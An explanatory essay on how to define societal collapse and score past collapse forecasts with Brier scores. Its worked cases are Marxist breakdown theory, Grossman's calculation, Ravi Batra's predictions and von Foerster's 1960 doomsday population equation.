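# Forecasting the Collapse of Societies: How Past Predictions Have Performed

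## What counts as a prediction of collapse and how to score one

A prediction of collapse is a claim that some large political or economic system, such as an empire, a state or capitalism itself, will break down. For more than 150 years, economists, historians, ecologists, computer modellers and intelligence analysts have tried to make such predictions scientifically. Marxists predicted the end of capitalism from the way it makes profits. Demographers predicted famine from birth rates. Later researchers simulated the world economy on computers, or searched decades of political data for signs that a state was about to fail. Some of the systems did collapse, while others have survived long past the predicted date.

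Comparing dates with events isn't enough to score these predictions. Scholars disagree about what counts as a collapse, and some of the best-known predictions only said what would happen if certain conditions held. A single right or wrong prediction is also little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because luck affects the result.

### What collapse means

Most later definitions of collapse start from the one in archaeologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). A society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity means roughly how many specialised roles and how much hierarchy a society has. "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire, which he considers a failed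 attempt at building an empire. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and a slower or smaller loss counts only as weakness or decline. Signs of collapse include weaker central control, less economic specialisation, less trade, less monumental building and a smaller territory under one government. Tainter explained collapse by diminishing returns on complexity, but the definition does not depend on that theory.

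Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, object that complexity is sometimes a burden and that shedding it can save a society. Their best example comes from Tainter's later work. In the seventh century the Byzantine Empire sharply cut its government and reorganised its economy around self-sufficient manors, and Tainter thought that this rejuvenated it. Yet his definition counts a rapid loss of established complexity as a collapse. Tainter could reply that Byzantium did not fall a whole level, as a state does when it breaks into chiefdoms. Steel and colleagues think this reply misses the point, because collapse cannot be defined as simplification if simplifying can be a way to avoid collapse.

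They propose instead that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to perform its basic functions, such as providing food, security and shelter, and when the loss is pervasive and hard to reverse. They compare this to a fallen house, which no longer shelters anyone and would have to be rebuilt from the ground up. A central government is only one of a society's systems, so a state can fail without its society collapsing.

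The choice of definition can determine whether a real case counts as a collapse. As Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo point out in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, the break-up of the European colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century was a collapse if the term means political fragmentation, though most people would celebrate it. The classic Maya are a harder case. Scholars agree that the class of divine kings had greatly diminished by the end of the classic period, but they still dispute whether Maya society collapsed. Under the basic-needs definition, the answer depends on whether the missing people starved, died in wars or moved away in search of something better.

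For anyone who wants to check a forecast, both definitions have a practical weakness. Cumming and Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, note that complexity is often impossible to measure, and the capacity to meet basic needs is not much easier to read from a ruined city. They set four conditions instead:

- the system loses its identity, meaning the key actors, parts and relationships that made it the system it was;
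- this happens fast, for human societies typically in under 25 years;
- the loss of people, wealth or other capital is substantial;
- the consequences outlast a generation.

The numbers help, but applying them still takes judgement. Their examples of events that people have labelled collapses include Detroit, which lost about 60 per cent of its population in 60 years and so seems to have declined too slowly to pass their own test of speed. They also accept that the same events can count as a collapse or a success, depending on which features the observer takes to define the system. Steel and colleagues make this an objection, arguing that a complete switch from fossil fuels to renewable energy by 2050 would meet the conditions for collapse, since oil companies, pipelines and tanker fleets would vanish within a generation.

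Competing definitions agree that a collapse is fast, deep and lasting. A usable working definition is a rapid, lasting loss of a society's political or economic organisation. A crisis, a recession or a change of government does not qualify. RealKM's *Collapse* reproduces a passage in which the geographer Jared Diamond draws a similar line, excluding both the American downturn of 2008 and Ireland's population loss in the potato famine of 1846–1851. A prediction that capitalism will end therefore gets no partial credit if only a recession follows.

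### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Forecasts, projections and scenarios can look alike in print. A forecast is a claim that a stated event will happen by a stated date, ideally with a probability, such as "there is a 30 per cent chance that this government will lose control of its capital before 2035". A projection is a model's result if its assumptions hold, such as "at present rates of borrowing, interest payments will exceed tax revenue in 2034". The modeller need not believe that borrowing will continue at those rates, and may have published the figure in the hope that it will not. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, for example one in which a default leads to secession. A finance ministry might use it to test its plans.

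In *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) says that a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it the most likely outcome. By that rule, the test is whether the author presented the outcome as the most likely one, not whether a computer model produced it. It is unfair to mark a projection as a failed forecast if its assumptions did not hold. But an author who told newspapers that disaster was coming is asking too much by later pleading that it was only a projection.

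### The Brier score

Once a forecast has a probability, a date and a clear event, scoring it is simple. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For N forecasts it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and somebody who answers 50 per cent to everything scores exactly 0.25. The squaring makes this a "proper" score, which means that forecasters get their best expected result by stating the probability they really believe.

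The average mixes several qualities, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use a standard way of separating them:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gave 20 per cent to each of a hundred events and about twenty of them happened, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate the cases where the event happens from those where it does not. Uncertainty does not depend on the forecasts and equals b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, or how often the event happens in comparable cases and periods.

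A forecaster can be well calibrated with no resolution. If one government in fifty falls each year, a forecaster who assigns 2 per cent to every country every year will be almost perfectly calibrated but will not have shown which countries are at greater risk. The base rate also depends on which countries one counts as comparable. Tetlock and colleagues, whose questions included the spread of nuclear weapons, observe that adding countries like Iceland and Fiji to the list of candidates lowers the rate, although nothing in the world has changed.

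Suppose a regime survives for nine years and falls in the tenth, and three people each repeat one probability of collapse every year. The first says 50 per cent. The error is 0.5 every year, whether the regime stands or falls, so the average score is 0.25. The second says 5 per cent and scores 0.0025 in each of the first nine years and 0.9025 in the tenth, an average of about 0.093. The third says 0 per cent and scores 0 in each of the first nine years and 1 in the tenth, an average of 0.10.

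The forecaster who stayed at 5 per cent scores best but gave no useful warning, because listeners had no more reason to leave the country in year ten than in year one. Perhaps more disturbing, the forecaster who ruled the event out scores only slightly worse, and far better than the one who kept raising the alarm.

The regime fell in one year out of ten, so the uncertainty part of the score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for all three forecasters. Their resolution is zero, because each gave the same number every year and so did not distinguish one year from another. They differ only in calibration error, which is 0.16 for the alarmed forecaster, 0.0025 for the calm one and 0.01 for the one who said never. Someone who had said 5 per cent for nine years and then 50 per cent in the tenth would have scored about 0.027, much better than any of the three, because that forecast separated the year the regime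 fell from the others.

A low Brier score on a rare event is not in itself evidence of foresight. It has to be compared with the score of a simple rule. Saying 10 per cent every year would have scored 0.09 here, better than all three, although only someone who already knew the outcome could have picked that number. Ten years of one regime is also far too little data to establish any forecaster's calibration. That requires forecasts for many countries over many years, which is one reason why single famous predictions are such weak evidence of forecasting skill.

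The logarithmic score would also have ranked the three forecasters differently. Its penalty is −ln(f) when the event happens and −ln(1 − f) when it does not. The calm forecaster still leads, with an average of about 0.35, and the alarmed one gets 0.69. But the penalty is infinite when an event given zero probability happens, so Tetlock and colleagues had to replace their forecasters' zeros with 1 per cent to keep the scores finite. How heavily to penalise a forecast of "never" depends on how harmful it is to miss a collapse, which is not a mathematical question.

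### How small risks add up

Claims about collapse usually concern decades, while the evidence is often about yearly risk. If the chance of an event is p in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance of getting through all n years without an event. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one event in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues describe two shortcuts that give the wrong answer. Some people add up the yearly risks and get 100 per cent, while others in effect average them and conclude that the risk for the whole century is still 1 per cent.

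The formula also changes the verdict on the three forecasters. Suppose each had fixed the yearly probabilities in advance, and a judge asks only whether the regime will fall within ten years.

| Stated chance each year | Average score on ten yearly questions | Implied chance over ten years | Score on the single ten-year question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99.9% | under 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.093 | 40.1% | 0.36 |
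| 0% | 0.10 | 0% | 1.00 |

The forecaster who scored worst on the yearly questions now has a nearly perfect score. Both columns are correct, because the alarmed forecaster was right that the regime would fall before the decade ended but had no idea when. People who defend or attack a famous prediction tend to choose the column that suits them, which gives readers an incomplete picture of the forecaster's accuracy.

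The historical lifespans of states give a rough base rate. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, puts the average lifespan at 326 years for all states and 155 for the largest, according to the Kirkus review of his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). If the yearly risk were constant, a typical state would have about a 26 per cent chance of ending within a century, and one of the largest states about a 48 per cent chance.

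A state's risk of ending probably changes with its age. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied premodern states using the survival analysis that biologists apply to the risk of death. The sample was 324 states across five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk rose steeply for about the first two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off. A single average therefore overstates the risk for a young state and understates it for an old one. A state can also end without a collapse, and whether premodern rates apply to modern states is a guess.

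### Why old predictions are hard to grade

All this assumes that the forecaster supplied a probability, a date and a clear event, but hardly any did. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from the record of forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead. He looked for existing studies that had graded large collections of old forecasts and commissioned a new one. He mainly found that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies.

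Some of the reasons lie in the forecasts themselves. Many are too imprecise to score. Others are precise, but the data needed to score them are missing. For example, graders had to use some guesswork to check a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000. Few forecasters said how confident they were, which matters because getting half of one's predictions right suggests good calibration at 50 per cent confidence but overconfidence at 90. There is rarely a baseline to show whether the questions were hard. Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate, since in many exercises nobody seems to have planned to check the answers, and Muehlhauser found no evidence that the people behind even the most prominent studies ever did. Finally, studies seldom show which methods caused the better forecasts, and old exercises may not resemble the forecasts one wants to make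 now.

Most of the review's examples concern technology, population and energy, where there are at least statistics to consult. Predictions of collapse have the same faults and several others.

The first obstacle to scoring a prediction is vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and no one can score it without deciding how accurate "reliable" is. "The system is entering its terminal crisis" is even harder to score. Tetlock and colleagues apply a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it means. Words for probability fail the test as easily as words for events. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a "fair chance" to the CIA's plan to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing a small force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The man who wrote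 the phrase later said that he had meant odds of three to one against. President Kennedy, who never heard the number, may well have taken the phrase as encouragement.

A prediction without a date cannot be refuted. "This regime cannot last" is true of every regime, and however long a regime survives, the forecaster can still say that it will fall eventually.

Forecasters also extend their deadlines. An analyst who gives a government five more years in 1990, again in 1995 and again in 2000 has made three forecasts, and a fair record lists all three. Otherwise, a forecaster can seem insightful just by repeating a prediction until it comes true. If the yearly risk of collapse is 1 per cent, anyone who renews a ten-year prediction every decade for a century has a 63 per cent chance of being right at some point, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

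People also remember the forecasters who were right and forget the rest. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it, with headlines like "He told us so", and credited them with superior forecasting ability. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use a small simulation to show how badly this can mislead. They drew 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve and compared an ideal forecaster, who knew everything knowable about each case in advance, with an "extremist", who always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Across all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. When they kept only the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

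Anyone who grades forecasters only after disasters will therefore reward people who always predict disaster, and forecasters can work this out. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that exaggerating does them no harm while things go well, because nobody is checking, and benefits them greatly when things go badly. The remedy is to collect all of a person's predictions of a crash and count how many were followed by one, instead of starting from a crash and looking for someone who predicted it.

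Some warnings prevent what they warn of. If a government reads a forecast of famine, imports grain and feeds its people, a good warning is recorded as a false alarm. This problem is real, but forecasters can also use it to excuse predictions that were wrong. The defence deserves credit only if there is evidence that someone with the power to act took the warning seriously and did enough to change the result. Forecasters can protect themselves by stating the condition in advance ("unless the government imports grain before the spring"), but if the government does import grain, the forecast can't be scored.

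Forecasters who name a date too soon can say they were right but early, and this defence is sometimes fair. Tetlock and colleagues compare the long-range forecaster to a structural engineer, who cannot name the day on which a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how fast the risk is rising. A person who saw a real weakness in a state and got the year wrong has understood something. But such people seldom describe a rising risk. They usually name a date with great confidence, which scores badly if the collapse comes later. Someone who gave a 90 per cent chance of collapse every year for a regime that fell in the tenth would have an average Brier score of 0.73, nearly three times the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 per cent every year.

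How much lateness to allow is a matter of convention, and conventions can be harsh as well as lenient. The study that Muehlhauser commissioned treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and allowed a 30 per cent margin of error. Its graders therefore rejected a 1978 forecast that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure for 1990 was 58.5 per cent, and Open Philanthropy's review considers the forecast nearly right, but it failed on timing because employment had already reached 55 per cent in 1985. Forecasters can avoid most of the argument by announcing a margin in advance, say three years either side on a twenty-year prediction, because admirers who choose the margin after the event can always make it wide enough for the forecast to count as correct.

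## Marxist predictions that capitalism would break down

Karl Marx gave a reason to expect the end of capitalism but no date. His followers argued for decades about whether he had predicted a breakdown at all. In 1929 one of them calculated the year of the breakdown, using assumptions he thought unrealistic.

### The falling rate of profit

Marx's reason concerned profits. He divided capital into two parts. Constant capital (c) pays for machinery, buildings and materials, which in his theory only pass their own value on to the product. Variable capital (v) pays wages. Workers add more value than they receive in wages, and the difference, called surplus value (s), is the source of all profit. The rate of profit is therefore

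s / (c + v)

In *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 after Marx's death, Marx gives the example of 100 workers who earn £100 in total and produce another £100 of surplus value. If they work with £50 of constant capital (machinery and materials), the rate of profit is 100/150, or 67 per cent. If they work with £400, it is 100/500, or 20 per cent. Competition pushes firms to use more machinery per worker, so Marx expected constant capital to grow faster than wages and the rate of profit to fall, even if the ratio of surplus value to wages stayed the same.

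Marx thought that total profit would normally keep rising even as the rate of profit fell, since a large capital earning 10 per cent can bring in more than a small one earning 30. He also listed forces that hold the rate up. Levy (1997), in *counteracting factors*, counts six: harder exploitation of workers, wages below their normal level, cheaper machinery and materials, a pool of unemployed labour, foreign trade, and the growth of share capital. Cheaper machinery is a difficulty for the theory because it comes from the same technical progress that is supposed to lower the rate. If machines get cheaper as fast as firms add them, c need not grow faster than v.

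According to the guide *Karl Marx's 'Capital'*, Marx was puzzled that the rate of profit had not fallen much further and faster. He came closest to a prediction when he remarked that, without counteracting tendencies, the process "would soon bring about the collapse of capitalist production". He did not say how strong those tendencies were or how long they would last.

Marxists disagreed about what the remark meant. The economist Henryk Grossman thought the counteracting tendencies explained only why the collapse would not come "soon". In *Law of the Accumulation and Breakdown* (1929), he complained that Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democrats, denied that Marx had a theory of breakdown. The Dutch astronomer and communist Anton Pannekoek interpreted the remark using the sentence before it, which is about capital gathering in a few hands. In *The theory of the collapse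 of capitalism* (1934), he concluded that by collapse Marx meant the replacement of capitalism by socialism, not an economy that stops working.

### Bernstein's evidence and Luxemburg's reply

By the 1890s the German Social Democrats had a practical reason to settle whether the economy would soon collapse, since the answer affected whether they would prepare for that day or put more effort into reforms. Eduard Bernstein, a party writer and former colleague of Engels, attacked the "theory of collapse" in an article of January 1898 and then in a book. In the book's preface, he rejected the idea that the bourgeois economy would soon collapse and that the party should adapt its tactics to this. He thought the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848 had been right about the general direction of events and mistaken mainly about how long they would take.

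Bernstein's statistics showed a growing number of people with income from property, whereas the middle class should have been shrinking if capital was gathering in ever fewer hands. Boudin (1907), in *The Theoretical System of Karl Marx*, considered this result suspicious, since nobody disputed that capital was becoming more concentrated. Bernstein attributed the growing number of owners to the joint-stock company, which can put production into one giant firm while dividing its ownership among thousands of shareholders. He also thought that credit, faster communications and employers' cartels had made general crises less likely.

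Rosa Luxemburg, Bernstein's best-known opponent, answered his point about crises by arguing that credit lets firms expand beyond what they can sell and then dries up when they need it most. The second edition of *Reform or Revolution?*, from 1908, could point to general crises in 1900 and 1907, soon after Bernstein had played down such crises. But capitalism recovered from both, so neither was a collapse.

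Luxemburg replied that Marx's analysis of the shrinking middle class did not require any definite rate of concentration, or the complete disappearance of small firms. This is a fair reading of Marx, but if no rate is required, Bernstein's figures cannot refute the theory, and no other figures can be used to predict when the breakdown will come. Her other main argument was that collapse is "the corner-stone of scientific socialism", because without it workers could never take over the property of the capitalists. This explains why socialists wanted the theory to be true, but it is not evidence for the theory.

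Bernstein's forecast was more accurate for the near future. Capitalism did end in Russia after the 1917 revolution, but Russia was a mostly agrarian country at war. For a few years, many communists believed that capitalism elsewhere was in its "mortal crisis". Pannekoek recalls that the Communist International dropped the idea once the revolutionary movement in western Europe had died down. The KAPD, a German splinter party, kept it.

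### Grossman's arithmetic

Luxemburg later tried to supply a mechanism. In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1912) she argued that a purely capitalist economy could not sell all it produced, so it needed customers outside capitalism and would collapse when it ran out of them. The Austrian socialist Otto Bauer answered in 1913 with a table of numbers in which an economy grows from year to year and sells everything to itself. Its assumptions are few:

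- constant capital starts at 200,000 and grows by 10 per cent a year;
- wages start at 100,000 and grow by 5 per cent a year, in line with the population;
- surplus value always equals wages;
- capitalists pay for all this growth out of the surplus and consume what is left.

In the first year the surplus is 100,000. The capitalists need 20,000 of it for additional machinery and materials and 5,000 for additional wages, which leaves them 75,000 to live on. Bauer calculated the first four years, found no difficulty, and concluded that growth could continue. Grossman kept Bauer's assumptions and calculated further years. The table gives his results in thousands.

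| Year | Constant capital | Wages (= surplus) | Investment required | Left for capitalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 20 | 1,222 | 253 | 135 | 118 |
| 30 | 3,170 | 412 | 338 | 74 |
| 34 | 4,641 | 500 | 489 | 11 |
| 35 | 5,106 | 525 | 537 | −12 |

The capitalists' consumption peaks in year 20 and then shrinks. In year 35 the required investment is 536,828 and the whole surplus is 525,319, so the surplus would fall 11,509 short even if the capitalists consumed nothing.

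A little algebra shows why. In year t, the amount left for the capitalists is

95,000 × 1.05ᵗ⁻¹ − 20,000 × 1.10ᵗ⁻¹

The first term is the surplus left after paying new wages, and the second is the cost of new machinery and materials. The second starts much smaller but grows faster, so it eventually overtakes the first. The two are equal when (1.10/1.05)ᵗ⁻¹ = 4.75, which gives t ≈ 34.5, between years 34 and 35.

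Grossman gave a general version of this formula, in which the date depends heavily on the starting numbers. If constant capital grows by 8 per cent a year instead of 10, the surplus lasts until year 65. The shortfall comes in year 50 if surplus value is twice the wage bill, and in year 20 if constant capital starts at 400,000. If constant capital grows at 5 per cent, the same rate as wages, there is never a shortfall.

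The surplus never falls in the scheme. As Marxist-Humanist Initiative's *Grossman's "Correction" of Marx's Law of the Tendential Fall* points out, it is assumed to rise by 5 per cent every year. The economy fails only because it has to add 10 per cent to its constant capital each year, whatever its profits are. This was Pannekoek's main objection. Investment comes out of profit, so capital cannot keep growing faster than the rate of profit allows. By year 35 the rate of profit is 9.3 per cent, while total capital is supposed to grow by about 9.5 per cent. Real firms in that position would buy fewer machines. Technical progress does not force them to buy what they cannot afford, and they often leave inventions unused. A fixed 10 per cent was a reasonable simplification for the four years Bauer covered, but over 35 years it causes the breakdown.

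Pannekoek also found a mistake in how Grossman handled the shortfall in year 35. Grossman let constant capital grow by its full 10 per cent and took the entire shortfall out of wages. This left 11,509 workers unemployed and 117,185 of capital idle for lack of workers, which looks like a slump. If constant capital and wages share the shortfall in proportion, fewer than 1,400 workers lose their jobs and no capital stands idle. Unemployment then rises very slowly, and there is no catastrophe.

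Grossman saw part of the problem, writing that capitalists would not wait passively for their income to vanish. From about year 21 of the model, they would cut wages or slow the growth of their investment to, say, 9.5 or 8 per cent. They could also export capital, or write down its value in a crisis and begin again from a lower level. He therefore thought the breakdown would normally appear as a series of crises, each restoring profits for a time.

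### Whether Grossman was making a forecast

Year 35 was not a forecast, since nothing ties year 1 to a calendar year. In a letter of June 1931 to the council communist Paul Mattick, Grossman called Bauer's scheme unrealistic and said he had only wanted to follow its argument to an absurd conclusion. He also denied that capitalism would break down automatically, since only working-class struggle could overturn it. His theory was meant to show when such a struggle could succeed.

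The 35 years are therefore a projection, not a false alarm. But Grossman also made an undated prediction about the real world. He wrote in his book that the system "tends relentlessly towards its final end" and that the forces delaying the end would themselves weaken. In the letter he added that the previous two years in the United States, Britain and Germany had confirmed his diagnosis "100 per cent".

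The Great Depression supports Grossman's theory less than he thought, because many theories predict slumps and the Depression ended in recovery. Pannekoek also noted that ordinary crises occur every five to seven years, when the economy in Grossman's scheme is still running smoothly, so the scheme cannot explain the events that were supposed to confirm it.

### Ravi Batra names the dates

Ravi Batra, an economist at Southern Methodist University, was not a Marxist, but he was much more willing to give dates. His 1978 book *The Downfall of Capitalism and Communism* predicted that both systems would fall by 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Dr. Doom' Stands by His Predictions of Gloom* (1991). That date is less firm than it looks, because one passage in the book puts the revolution against capitalism 25 to 50 years away, between 2003 and 2028.

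The theory came from Batra's Indian mentor, P. R. Sarkar, who taught that warriors, intellectuals and "acquisitors" (people who live for money) take turns dominating society. The age of acquisitors ends in chaos, and then the cycle restarts. In *The Great Depression of 1990*, a number one bestseller in 1987, Batra added a timetable in which inflation peaks about every 30 years, roughly the time a generation takes to forget its mistakes. He expected a great crash every 60 years, counting from the last one in 1929, because after each crash wealth takes two generations to become as concentrated again.

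Communist governments fell across eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, well before Batra's deadline. Capitalism did not collapse by the deadline, and the great depression he predicted did not come. A recession did begin in 1990, and in February 1991 Batra told the Los Angeles Times that unemployment would reach 10 to 15 per cent by the end of the year and that by 1995 America would have soup lines worse than those of the 1930s. The recession was over by the spring, and unemployment ended the year at 7.3 per cent. He was closer on Japan, where he expected land prices to crash in 1991, and they began a very long fall around then.

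Batra's 1978 book can be scored generously as one hit, on communism, and one false alarm, on capitalism. The hit is generous because communist parties still govern China and a few other countries. Batra deserves some credit for it, since he published the prediction more than a decade ahead. But it is very little evidence for the theory, which predicted collapse for both systems when only one was about to fall, and so had no resolution in scoring terms. If Batra had put the chance of collapse at 90 per cent in each case, his average Brier score would have been 0.41, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent to both.

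People nevertheless gave Batra credit for the half of his prediction that had come true. In 1990, the prime minister of Italy awarded him a medal for the prediction, ten years before capitalism was supposed to break down.

The depression forecast was wrong and poorly reasoned. In *Review of Ravi Batra, The Great Depression of 1990*, the forecasting researcher Armstrong (1988) pointed out that the money cycle rested on only six repetitions, one of which did not fit. Armstrong also gave the book a score of zero on a checklist of good forecasting practice and predicted that Batra would become "rich and wrong". In *Dharma and Depressions*, the economist Warren Robinson objected that cycles in money and inflation have nothing to do with warriors or acquisitors. Robinson also asked how Batra's proposed taxes and reforms could prevent the crash if the law of social cycles was as inescapable as Batra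 claimed. Armstrong saw a commercial advantage in offering such advice, because if the disaster doesn't come, the author can say that the advice prevented it.

### A tendency without a date

A Marxist can reasonably reply that Batra's failure does not refute Marx or Grossman, because they described a tendency and never set a deadline. A tendency can exist while other forces counteract it, as gravity pulls on an aeroplane throughout its flight. Marx named the opposing forces in advance, so his followers did not invent them to explain away a failure, and Grossman's formula specifies which conditions hasten the breakdown and which delay it. Marxist Left Review, which defends Grossman, argues that the same tendency makes repeated crises unavoidable, and crises have continued to occur.

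Engineers can measure an aeroplane's weight and lift separately and work out in advance when it will come down, but nobody has done the same for capitalism's tendency towards a falling rate of profit and the forces that counteract it. If a falling rate is taken as evidence of the tendency, and a steady or rising rate as evidence of the counteracting forces, no figure could count against the theory. To make it testable, its defenders would have to measure those forces independently and say in advance how far the rate of profit should fall after allowing for them.

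Some parts of the theory are easier to test. Its starting point is that constant capital outgrows wages in value. If the ratio of constant capital to wages stayed level for several decades while technology advanced, the rate of profit would no longer have the cause Marx gave for its tendency to fall. In Grossman's version, investment must also take a growing share of the surplus, so the share that capitalists consume falls from 75 per cent in year 1 to 47 per cent in year 20 and 2 per cent in year 34. If the share they consume held steady over a century, that would count heavily against his version.

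Grossman's boldest claim was that wages under "pure capitalism" must fall continuously beyond a certain stage, even if they rose at first. Real wages in the rich capitalist countries are now several times what they were in 1929. A defender can answer that those countries have not yet reached the late stage, or that trade and cheaper machinery have postponed it. Either may be true, but the theory provides no way to recognise the late stage before wages start to fall.

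## Predictions of population doomsday and mass famine

Unlike Marx's followers, who had a reason to expect collapse but set no date for it, several scientists who wrote about population growth in the 1960s gave dates. One paper predicted the day on which the number of people would become infinite, and a bestselling book predicted the decade in which hundreds of millions would starve.

### The doomsday equation

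In *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that doomsday would fall on Friday, 13 November 2026. They based the date on 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves.

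In the simplest model of a population, the growth rate is constant, so the population grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. Biologists often assume instead that the growth rate falls as a population gets denser and its members compete for food. Fruit flies in milk bottles roughly follow this pattern, and their numbers level off.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought that humans might do the opposite, because people can communicate and form coalitions. In the language of game theory, humanity increasingly acts as a single player against nature, and a bigger coalition may play better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population:

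growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

Here N is the number of people, and a and k are constants to be found from the data. The best value for k was 0.99, so the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, and twice as many people grow at about twice the percentage rate. Solving the equation gives the population in year t:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and N grows without limit. With the exponent rounded to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. It is 2.8 billion with 64 years left, 5.6 billion after another 32 years, 11.2 billion after 16 more and 22.4 billion after 8 more. Since 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 and so on never adds up to more than 64, infinitely many doublings fit in before 2026.87.

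The curve missed the 24 estimates by only about 7 per cent on average. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Counting in years since Christ, they themselves had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last observation, but the population on their curve becomes infinite over that period.

They also ran the equation backwards for fun. It put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

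### How the equation performed

The table compares the equation with the actual population, in billions. The last column gives the yearly growth rate that the equation implies.

| Year | Equation | Actual | Growth rate in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

The equation predicts a population of 205 billion at the start of 2026. The actual figure is around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

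For more than thirty years, though, the real population was larger than the equation said it should be. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an update in 1987 under the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which appears in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. It was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper and doomsday, as the mathematician Brad Willms noted in the abstract of a talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

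By then the reasoning behind the equation had already failed. It required the growth rate to keep rising, but the real rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell. By about 1980 it was below the equation's rate. The population stayed above the curve into the 1990s only because it had earlier grown faster than the equation predicted.

This is probably why scholars date the failure so differently. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, look at growth rates and find that the pattern changed about six decades ago. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed for Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, compares population totals and says the prediction first became inaccurate around 1993. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*,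 fitted a similar curve to data from 1700 to 2000, which moved the year of infinite population to 2030, and found that the population stopped following this curve after 2000.

The equation's early success is also less impressive when compared with a simple rule. Assuming constant growth of 2 per cent a year from the 1960 population would have given 4.1 billion for 1975, 5.5 billion for 1990, 6.7 billion for 2000 and 9.9 billion for 2020. These figures are closer to the actual population than the equation's on all four dates. Choosing 2 per cent takes some hindsight, but it was roughly the growth rate at the time.

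Growth slowed because women had fewer children, from about five on average in the 1960s to a little over two now. The equation did not allow for this because its only variable was the number of people.

Yakovenko's replacement for the equation may soon fail too. It predicts that the world's population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, a total the world seems to have passed already. The World Bank figures he used are slightly lower than the United Nations figures, but even they showed 8.06 billion people in 2023, and the population grows by tens of millions every year.

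### Whether the authors believed it

The fitted date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and the choice of 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. The paper gives a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, from spring 2021 to spring 2032, so the predicted period has not yet ended. But even with the date moved to the end of that range and the other constants unchanged, the equation gives 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the real number.

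The date is a projection, since the paper's subtitle makes it conditional on growth continuing as it had over the previous two thousand years. The authors did not want that growth to continue, and they ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the population steady as a thermostat does with temperature. It would have to cut the average family to just over two children. They mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one suggestion and space travel as another.

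Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls von Foerster describing the 1960 paper as tongue-in-cheek. By this account, it was meant to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to persuade people to limit population growth before finite resources limited it. Rocha was responding to Javier Birchenall's "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", which *Science* published shortly before the predicted date. Rocha says Birchenall credits the 1960 paper with an innovative model and some successful predictions before its final failure, but misses the joke.

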